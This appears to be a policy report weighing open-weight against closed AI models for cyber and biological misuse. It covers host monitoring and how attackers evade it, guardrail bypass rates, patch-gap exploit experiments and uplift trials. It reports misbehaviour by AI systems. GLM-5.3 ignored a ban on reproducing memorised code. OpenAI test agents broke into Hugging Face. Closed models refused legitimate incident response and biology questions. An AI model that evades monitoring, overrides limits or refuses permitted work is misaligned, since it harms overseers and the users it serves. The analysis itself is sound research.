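None of this evidence shows what share of misuse hosts detect. Hosts' reports cover only users the hosts caught, and exposed servers reveal only careless attackers, so a careful attacker whom no host caught would appear in neither. Bengio and colleagues found the same gap for AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail, where many cases are known but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

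### How far attackers got

Hosts have caught some attackers before they achieved anything and others after they had robbed many organisations. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 has examples of both. The company's automatic systems banned accounts linked to a North Korean malware campaign before the users had sent any requests. Another attacker, apparently working from China, had used Claude for nine months in operations against critical infrastructure in Vietnam.

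The same report describes an extortionist who used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer. He had attacked 17 organisations by the time Anthropic stopped him. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) reports that he had stolen medical records, bank details and Social Security numbers, and demanded ransoms sometimes exceeding half a million dollars. Anthropic banned him and built a new detector for similar behaviour. These steps may have protected later targets, but the data had already been stolen.

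Anthropic's best-known case is an espionage campaign that it disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few decisions. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

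Monitoring plausibly did some good here. The attackers lost their main tool while the campaign was still running, and some targets found out about the campaign. Neither would have happened if the attackers had used a private copy of the model. But the host saw the attack while it was under way and did not prevent the first break-ins.

The criminals that the security company SOCRadar described in October 2026 got further. They were affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen, and worked with them to break into networks, steal data and demand money. According to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026), a human operator gave the AI a prompt written for each victim and approved every step, and the AI carried out the intrusion. The affiliates reached commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that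 passes requests on to many companies' models. The logs held 8,257 messages in 133 sessions, and the affiliates had targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

The ransomware affiliates' AI sessions averaged about 60 messages each, which should be enough for a monitor to recognise a break-in. Because the prompts were specific to each victim, a host reading them might also have known whom to warn. But it was an outside firm, SOCRadar, that discovered the activity, when it found the affiliates' own servers exposed. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) counts seven such servers, which also held stolen credentials and 46 versions of the program that encrypts victims' files. Not every target became a victim, and the hosts may have blocked some requests. Even so, this case is strong evidence that hosting a model doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop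 people from misusing it.

In a larger campaign that began on 25 September 2026, one hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks and breached about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*). The hacker paid about $5,000 to use DeepSeek and Claude Code, or roughly $50 per successful breach. Security researchers discovered this campaign as well.

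Attacks are also getting faster. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a case from Google in which attackers used AI agents to take over a cloud resource, then planned, built and ran a mass theft of passwords, all in less than six hours. A ten-day investigation like Anthropic's would have been far too slow. To stop an attack this fast, a host needs software that blocks requests automatically, which will sometimes block honest security work.

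### Which models attackers use

A banned user can open another account. In June 2025 OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer who used a series of throwaway accounts, so losing any one of them was only a small setback. OpenAI found no sign that his malware had spread widely.

Attackers also use other people's accounts. In October 2026 a hacker broke into accounts on the coding platform OpenCode and ran up charges of as much as $1,700 for some users, Forlini reports. An advertisement beside SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) claims that more than 80,000 organisations have had AI logins stolen, though SOCRadar sells protection against such thefts, so the figure should be treated with some caution. SecurityBrief describes a more elaborate method observed by Google, in which an intruder got into a victim's cloud account, switched on AI services there and asked for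 more graphics hardware. An attacker using a stolen account looks to the host like a paying customer with a good record, at least at first, and identity checks do little to stop them because the account's real owner has already passed those checks.

Attackers' ability to switch models is a more serious problem for the case against release, because a closed host's refusal does little if the attacker can get the same help from another model. OpenAI reported one apparent example in February 2026. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. The user later returned with a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

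Google's November 2026 findings show attackers combining models from the start. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a move from simple prompting towards systems of several AI agents. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that one system, which Google named "exploit_agent", used both frontier models and models running on the attackers' own machines. It watched for security updates to widely used software and compared the code before and after each update to infer what flaw had been fixed. It then wrote and ran an attack on computers that had not yet installed the update. Google believes this was the first cyberattack in which AI did everything from finding the flaw to breaking in. Files on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

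Using a hosted model alongside a local one weakens the host's monitoring, even if the hosted model has good safeguards. Programmers routinely compare two versions of a program, so if the attackers gave that task to the hosted model and the more incriminating ones to a local model, the host would have had little reason for suspicion. The attackers could also easily replace a hosted model that began refusing requests, provided that another was good enough.

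Other evidence suggests that attackers still value closed models. When a model refused a request, the ransomware affiliates that SOCRadar studied usually kept trying with it rather than switching to another. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that a criminal AI service advertised as independent actually relied on commercial models. The groups that CrowdStrike studied mostly used Claude, although they also had DeepSeek. However, *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* (Antipov, 2026) reported in June that hackers were avoiding those three closed services en masse. The conflicting findings may describe different groups of criminals.

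Many attackers use closed models, where they face refusals, bans and record-keeping, when they could download a model instead. They may find closed models better or more convenient, in which case losing access hurts them and monitoring is useful. Monitoring is much less useful if they stay because they don't expect hosts to catch them. The first explanation will weaken if open-weight models catch up. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Fortune that attackers can already use open models of similar ability, which may be harder to set up but cost less.

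### Whether the harm still happens

Evidence is scarcest on what banned users do next. Hosts can count the accounts they close, but not the crimes people would have used those accounts to commit. OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that attackers were mostly adding AI to their old methods to work faster, not gaining new abilities from its models. If so, many could have continued without AI, but more slowly. Models have improved much since then, so OpenAI's finding is weak evidence about attacks in late 2026.

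Losing access to a model should matter most to people with little skill of their own. They may not understand what the model was doing well enough to continue, while a skilled group may write the missing code itself. Two of CrowdStrike's four groups showed less technical ability than the others but still broke into several targets. CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next year (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*).

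Beginners are also the least likely to set up a large model on rented machines, so hosts probably have the most influence over the people AI helps most. This is the best argument the cases offer that closed weights protect against misuse, but it depends on beginners having no easier way to use an open-weight model.

In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google described an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. It believes an attacker developed the exploit with AI and planned to use it on a large scale, and says its early discovery of the exploit "may have prevented that from happening". Defenders can find such an exploit whichever model produced it.

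### Hosts of open-weight models

Many people who use an open-weight model pay a hosting service for each token the model processes instead of downloading the model. The hacker who attacked 1,200 websites apparently used DeepSeek this way, since the $5,000 bill was for tokens.

Cost is a good reason to use a host instead of renting machines to run the model. Suppose machines large enough for a leading open-weight model rent for $50 an hour. Running them continuously for three weeks would cost about $25,000, five times what the hacker paid for all the AI in his campaign. A host can charge less because many customers share the same machines. A gang that has steady work for the model, or needs it for only a few hours, might still prefer to rent machines.

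These hosts could monitor their customers as closely as Anthropic or OpenAI can, but many do much less. Screening costs money and sometimes blocks honest customers, who can get the same model from a competitor. Some customers also choose a host because it promises not to keep their requests. If someone commits a crime with the model, the public may blame the developer, whose name is on the model, rather than the host.

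Responsibility for monitoring is less clear when a request passes through an intermediary such as OpenRouter. The intermediary knows who the customer is, but the company that runs the model may see only traffic from the intermediary. Either could look for misuse, but each may assume that the other is doing it. OpenRouter offers both closed and open-weight models, so this weakness can affect both.

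Malware can use hosted open-weight models too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described programs that call a language model while they run, which lets them change their behaviour on a victim's computer. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* names Gemini and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder among the models these programs used. One program, which Google linked to the Russian state group APT28, reached Qwen through a service run by Hugging Face. Hugging Face could in principle have blocked those requests, just as Google could block requests to Gemini.

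A government that wants more monitoring could require it of hosting services without restricting the publication of weights. This would affect attackers who lack the money or skill to run a large model themselves. Others could use a host in a country without the rule, install the model on rented cloud machines, or run it on their own hardware, and those with the worst intentions have the most reason to do so. A cloud company can usually tell that a customer is using a lot of graphics hardware, but it doesn't normally check what the customer is running.

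### What defenders can see when the model is private

Even when the model is private, most crimes leave traces elsewhere.

| Trace | Who can see it | If the attacker runs a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | The host | Hidden, unless someone gets into the attacker's machines |
| Payment for the model | The host and payment companies | Gone, though rented machines leave a bill |
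| Scans, login attempts and stolen data leaving a network | The target and its internet provider | Still visible |
| Malware and changed files | The target and security companies | Still visible |
| Servers used to control an attack | Server companies, police and researchers | Still visible if someone finds them |
| Ransom payments | Victims, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and police | Still visible |

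These traces matter a good deal in practice. SOCRadar and CrowdStrike discovered their attackers through exposed servers, and could have done so even if the attackers had used private copies. The logs might still have been available, since software that runs an agent often saves its conversations. Otto reports that Google's "exploit_agent" sacrificed stealth for speed and left easily noticed traces on the machines it attacked. The ransomware affiliates recorded in their own notes that they had mixed results against the security software that large companies install on their computers.

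Experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think familiar security measures and policies can largely control the threat from AI agents. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for stopping harm at its targets.

Traces of an attack appear at the host before they appear at the target. A host may see someone asking about a company's software days before the break-in, while the company sees nothing until the first scan or login attempt. If the whole attack takes less than six hours, that difference may determine whether anyone responds in time. The host can also see all of an attacker's targets, so it can warn the thirtieth organisation after seeing the attack on the first. If the attacker runs the model privately, the organisations have to share what they have seen with each other, and a small hospital with no security staff may not have noticed anything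 to share.

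## Whether attackers or defenders gain more in cybersecurity

A model that helps a gang break into a hospital's network can also help the hospital find the weakness first. Which of them gains more depends largely on how quickly people fix software flaws and install the fixes.

### When openness favours neither side

In the early 2000s, Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, worked out under what conditions openness would help attackers and defenders equally. He was writing about publishing a program's source code, but the argument applies to anything that makes flaws easier to find, including an AI model.

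A large program contains many flaws. Testers find the easy ones first, so each further flaw takes longer. In Anderson's model, once defenders have tested a program for *t* hours, another hour of searching turns up about *K*/*t* flaws, where *K* is a constant that depends on the program. Now everyone gets a tool that makes an hour of searching λ times as productive. The defenders' *t* hours do the work of λ*t* hours, so an hour of searching without the tool would now turn up only *K*/(λ*t*) flaws. But the attackers have the tool too, and each of their hours is worth λ of the old ones:

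λ × *K*/(λ*t*) = *K*/*t*

Attackers find flaws exactly as fast as they did before.

Anderson said this held only in an ideal world. For it to hold, defenders have to repeat their testing with the new tool before attackers start using it, fix everything they find, and get each fix to every user at once. The biggest problem in practice is that fixes spread slowly. A flaw remains useful to attackers as long as some people haven't installed the fix, and publishing the fix shows attackers where the flaw is.

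Slow patching leaves users vulnerable for longer when AI models help attackers work faster. If a fix takes 30 days to reach most users and an attacker needs 25 days to build an attack from it, those users are vulnerable for 5 days. If a model cuts the attacker's work to 2 days and the fix still takes 30, they are vulnerable for 28.

In practice, defenders have some advantages. A company can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and fixing a flaw once can stop every attacker who would have used it.

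Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether a good fix exists and how easily it spreads, and the answers differ between products. A web browser that updates itself does well on both. A hospital scanner may have a fix too, but someone has to take the machine out of use to install it, and the maker of an older scanner may have gone out of business. The same model could therefore make browsers safer and hospitals less safe.

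### What GLM-5.3 can do

At least five groups had tested GLM-5.3's hacking abilities by the end of October 2026, two months after Z.ai published the model's weights. On 17 September, CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to Fasano and colleagues.

Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, for instance to seize control of a computer. Ariel Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3 failed about seven times in eight, but an attacker working on his own copy of the target's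 software loses only time and the money spent on computing when an attempt fails.

The two models differ far more in their guardrails. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's guardrails between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their guardrails in place. This comparison matters mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through a host, since anyone who runs it privately can remove its guardrails.

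*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model before GLM-5.3, achieved the most severe kind of exploit on none of 41 tasks, while the top closed models with their guardrails off did so on an average of 20. Japan's AI Safety Institute confirmed Z.ai's claim of rapid progress, finding GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

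GLM-5.3's unexpected skill at hacking came partly from deliberate training. Axios reports that its developer had the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. A developer that wants to sell a good security tool has a reason to train the same ability that worries people.

The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, coordinate steps that depended on each other and recover from mistakes. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, beginning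 with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

Irregular also found that memorized code may have inflated some scores for finding flaws. Its researchers inserted flaws into well-known open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, code that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. A model that remembers the original program can notice what someone has changed. This wouldn't work on a genuine undiscovered flaw, because the original would contain it too. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so such tests may exaggerate the abilities of both open and closed models.

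GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular forbade it. An agent that ignores restrictions is a bigger problem for a defender than for a criminal who doesn't care what it breaks, because the defender has to let it work on live systems that people depend on.

### How long defenders had

Estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models in hacking range from about four months to seven.

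| Who measured it | Open-weight model | Roughly equal to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, on short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, on short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |

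AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually take deep expertise. AISI also built simulated company networks. An attack on one of them takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI gives this result less weight because it had only a few networks, and they had no security staff or software responding to attacks.

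CAISI reached a similar estimate in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It found the model less advanced in general ability than in hacking, and about equal in general ability to a closed model released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* instead reports a general lag of four months and a longer lag in hacking. The groups used different tests and studied different models, so the two-month difference between their estimates probably means little.

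One important ability can also spread faster than the average lag suggests. AISI cautioned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had nearly caught up with Claude Mythos Preview on the exploit counts in less than five months.

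Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. One attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, so its low price doesn't make it better value on hard targets. On easier tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 each time and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. That difference would help an attacker with thousands of poorly protected targets, but also a school that wanted to check its own systems.

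Through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, selected defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. This is the best evidence that a period of restricted access can do some good.

It is hard to say how much harm this prevented. Attackers might never have found many of the flaws. Others may still be open on some computers, since someone has to confirm each flaw, then write and test a repair, before users can install it. The total also depends on who took part, because small projects and organisations outside the programme had to wait for the results.

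A company can also find software flaws before it publishes a model's weights. When Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3, it listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). But the projects' developers had only two weeks after that announcement before the weights were released.

Some people think governments should put little effort into prolonging the lag. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems. It predicts that people will eventually run models as capable as Mythos 5 on desktop computers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched the frontier within a year.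 Even so, a delay of a few months could be worthwhile, as Toner argues.

### Turning repairs into attacks

Epoch AI directly tested whether an open-weight model can exploit slow patching. Mozilla publishes the code of many Firefox security fixes before the update containing them reaches users, which leaves an interval known as the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 tried to use this gap.

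The model had up to 48 hours to build an attack on each version of Firefox, using only information that was public when that version came out. It built a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. If a user visited a malicious web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. Firefox has about 200 million users.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment to run them in, cost more than $100,000, or at least $16,700 per version. A criminal starting from nothing might pay closer to the higher figure and would need people who could do the preparation. If somebody shared a finished setup, others could attack each new version for about $1,000.

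Attacks of this kind existed before, but they took considerable time and expertise or special access to a leading closed model. Ament and colleagues think few attackers could manage them, so the experiment is fairly good evidence that GLM-5.3 increased what a less skilled attacker could do. It is weaker evidence about running the model privately, because the researchers used hosts, none of which stopped them. Better monitoring by the hosts might have blocked the work without restricting the weights.

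Having an exploit is only part of a crime. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the attacker still has to set up a malicious website, get people to visit it, and do something profitable with their files.

The model failed against Google's Chrome, although Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 on that attempt too. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a more capable model might succeed. They mention that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not then public, might be better at this work. Still, the model they tested defeated one browser and failed against another on a similar budget, so a product's own defences matter.

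Firefox's users also benefited, because the open-weight model led to the repair of one flaw before there was any report of a criminal using that flaw. The attacks on the most recent versions needed this second flaw, which nobody had published, to get past the browser's normal protections. Ament and colleagues told Mozilla about it, and Mozilla repaired it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Future attacks of this kind should now be harder.

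Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly. If a fix becomes public just after one update, users wait about seven days for the next. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit then has five days to use it, and one who needs 12 hours has six and a half. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which is awkward for open-source projects because they normally work in public. Keeping source code private may not help for much longer either, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what a fix changed in Windows, which is closed-source. Ament and colleagues did not test whether open-weight models can do this, and they make no claim about whether such models favour attackers or defenders overall.

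### When closed models refused to help

The best example of why defenders might want their own copy of a model comes from Hugging Face. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, leading American models refused to help its staff investigate. The staff used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios.

This incident fits what Narayanan and Kapoor had warned, that refusals would obstruct defenders. An investigator has to ask what a piece of hostile code does and how the intruder might use it next, and these questions can look like a request for help with an attack. GLM-5.2 was available immediately, and no provider had to approve the work.

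The intruder was also OpenAI's own closed model. Keeping a model's weights closed is supposed to let the developer keep control of it, but OpenAI lost control of this one during a test. Its customer filters were little use because no customer was involved. The incident therefore counts against the assumption that a closed model is a safe alternative, although it does not show that the same model would have done less damage if OpenAI had published its weights.

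Hugging Face might not have needed open weights if it had already had trusted access, meaning an approved account for a model without the usual refusals. But an organisation would have to apply before it knew it would need help, and the provider in this case would have been OpenAI or one of its competitors.

The example supports having some capable open-weight model more than it supports releasing each new one. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking but was still good enough for the investigators. They could have used it even if Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3. Defenders may need a stronger model when attackers use stronger ones, but a slightly weaker model can still read logs and explain an intruder's commands.

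### The October 2026 wave

In October 2026, companies and governments disclosed so many flaws and break-ins that security experts began calling it "Black October". The two most serious flaws were in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. An attacker could use them to take control of the computer running a site.

Closed models played a large part in finding the flaws. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several groups used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the problem. One flaw had been in PHP for 14 years. Someone noticed it in 2024, but people didn't consider it significant at the time.

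The PHP developers planned to announce the flaws and release the fixes together on 21 October. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, heard the Friday before that something was wrong with PHP. That night his team independently found the same flaw by giving a frontier model a very simple request. Others could presumably do the same once they had a hint, so the flaws would not have stayed secret for long. Amazon reported attacks as early as 17 October, four days before the announcement.

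The plan then failed when Lorenc's company shipped repaired versions early and the secret became public more than six hours before the official fix. The discussion site 4chan stopped accepting posts, and smaller sites such as the explain xkcd wiki went offline to wait for the fix, so they lost service without anyone having to attack them.

The Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, came under attack soon after the announcement. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, said that staff used Claude to write fixes for the older versions of PHP they were running, then used models on their own machines to simulate attacks and check the fixes. The site was offline only briefly. Kahle did not explain why staff divided the work this way, but it let them use the best closed model for the difficult repair and local models for work that a closed service might have refused.

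Most website owners had no such staff. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had seen no attacks by 21 October. On 26 October it added the PHP flaws to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers were using and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to repair them, according to *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026). Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI was making old flaws cheaper to find and exploit while defence had not sped up. He thinks this could be temporary, because AI might one day install urgent repairs without interrupting a website.

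The PHP crisis in October shows how much trouble slow patching can cause, but it is weaker evidence about open weights. People trying to prevent attacks started the crisis using closed models, and it is unclear which models, if any, the first attackers used. Open-weight models may have mattered more after the announcement, when anyone could study the patch, as GLM-5.3 had done with Firefox. If so, they were responsible for only some of the later attacks.

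If defenders had not looked for the more serious PHP flaws, those flaws would have remained, and attackers with a capable model might have found them first and kept quiet. A rise in disclosed vulnerabilities can therefore mean that defenders are making progress, even though it makes the following weeks more dangerous. Lambert notes reports that emergency security teams were under strain and takes this as a sign that the system is working. He expects the number of newly found flaws to keep rising for some time before it levels off.

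### Lambert's prediction

On 6 October, before the PHP crisis, Nathan Lambert argued that the warnings about open-weight hacking models were exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had reached roughly the level of Claude Mythos Preview, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April. He expected that such a release would have led to more security incidents, but thought they would have looked like existing trends speeding up.

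Lambert wanted to judge the other side by its forecasts. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Anthropic had written that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Mowshowitz had predicted chaos if attackers obtained the model, which Lambert considers more reasonable than the other statements. The absence of major attacks in September is real evidence against the strongest of these claims. If a model of this kind made it easy for any criminal to cripple essential services, someone would probably have done so quickly.

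But September is poor evidence of what would have happened in April. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the defenders in Project Glasswing had been using Claude Mythos Preview for months and had found thousands of flaws. If Anthropic had leaked its model at the start, attackers would have had the same ability before defenders had done most of that work. Lambert's comparison therefore cannot show whether the calm after GLM-5.3 came because the danger was small or because the delay worked.

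A month is also a short time for criminals to learn a new tool, build it into their operations and choose targets. Victims may take more than a month to discover a break-in, and they usually cannot tell which model the intruder used. The October attacks therefore do not refute Lambert, since nobody has shown that open-weight models caused most of them.

On 30 October, after readers had criticised his prediction, Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by it but was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert. He doubted that "fine" was the right word for a period in which companies would have to spend heavily to change how they work with software. An apparent theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance the day before did not change his mind, because that industry has always suffered large thefts. He would be more worried if public infrastructure started failing.

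He now says he is closer to thinking that open models balance attack and defence. The Internet Archive and Hugging Face have used them for defence, though both have skilled engineers, which most small organisations lack.

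## How much help a model gives towards biological weapons

In software, defenders can use a model to find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to every user, sometimes within days. Protecting people from a new virus takes longer, because a vaccine has to pass trials before factories make it and clinics give it to millions of patients. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* that variants of the COVID-19 virus spread around the world in weeks, while developing and distributing countermeasures took over a year.

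Defenders gain less from holding a model's weights against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. A hospital can use a model to search its own network for security flaws that criminals would exploit, but a city can't protect itself from a disease with a similar search. Models can speed up research on vaccines and treatments, though the benefits arrive slowly. Many of the researchers doing this work are at universities and companies that could apply for trusted access instead of holding the weights.

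Biologists lose useful help when closed models refuse their questions. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how a scientist and a colleague asked several models a question about preparing patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight models all answered, and the colleague, an expert on the subject, gave the best of them 85%. The older Claude Opus 5 also answered and got 75%. This is one question marked by one person, but researchers commonly complain about such refusals.

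A record without successful attacks is also less informative in biology than in hacking. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one group a year makes a serious attempt at a biological attack. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of five years without a successful attack is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. If open-weight models triple the chance of success to 3%, the chance of five such years is still 0.97⁵, or about 86%. Five years without a successful attack would therefore be weak evidence about whether the models had raised the success rate. Hackers make so many attempts that a tripling of their success rate would soon show up in the figures.

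The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack may happen, whether by cyber, biological or chemical means. People can check these predictions only after an attack, so until then most of the evidence has to come from experiments.

### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the best alternative they have. To measure it, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups. One group can use AI models and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Both attempt the same task, and ideally the grader doesn't know who was in which group.

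Researchers assign people to the groups at random because more skilled or motivated people might otherwise choose the AI group. They include the internet group to measure marginal risk, since they would otherwise credit the model with everything people could have found through a search engine. If 10% of the internet group and 15% of the AI group succeed, the AI group is 1.5 times as likely to succeed.

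The result also depends on the task. Researchers can most easily ask for written answers or a plan. But laboratory work takes tacit skills, such as keeping samples free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and people learn these mainly by practice. A person with a correct plan may therefore be unable to carry it out.

A 2023 experiment by Gopal and colleagues tested only planning and had no comparison group that used only the internet. Seventeen people, from beginners to graduate students in biology, posed as openly malicious users who wanted to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. They questioned two versions of Llama 2, then the largest open-weight model. Meta's original almost always refused overtly malicious requests, while a modified version, whose refusals had cost about $200 to remove, nearly always tried to help.

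No participant got a complete plan in the one to three hours available, although one came very close. The experiment was good evidence that a model's refusals would be removed after its release, but weak evidence that the model helped participants more than published sources would have, since Gopal and colleagues accept that a sufficiently skilled person could have worked out several routes from those sources. The model also invented facts and references, which wasted the participants' time.

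### Trials on paper and on computers

Later trials added the comparison group. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran its own trials on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found notable uplift in tasks about acquiring biological weapons. The results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. But trials of this kind had been very small, some with only eight to ten people.

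Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices for a larger study in 2025. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. They were assigned to work either with or without AI, and each typically did one long computer task. The AI users could switch between several closed models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later on, Claude Opus 4.

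Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, a little more than tripling. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who worked without it.

However, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. A novice can do well on such a test mostly by copying the model's answer, so the score may reflect the model's ability more than the person's. Participants showed no benefit from AI on one long task, in which everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. This suggests that much of a model's value lies in finding the right source. That result is uncertain, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

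The models in this study had their guardrails on, and 89.6% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. If guardrails on closed models hardly hinder people, removing them adds little harm. But the participants were answering scientific test questions, which filters are less likely to block than openly malicious requests. Developers of closed models may also have become stricter since 2025, as Opus 5.5's refusal suggests.

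### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence about practical work comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that modelled the stages of producing a virus. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus.

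The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which of the laboratory's materials they needed. They could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters switched off, though this did not remove any refusals trained into the models.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

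So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They estimate that, at the rates they saw, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

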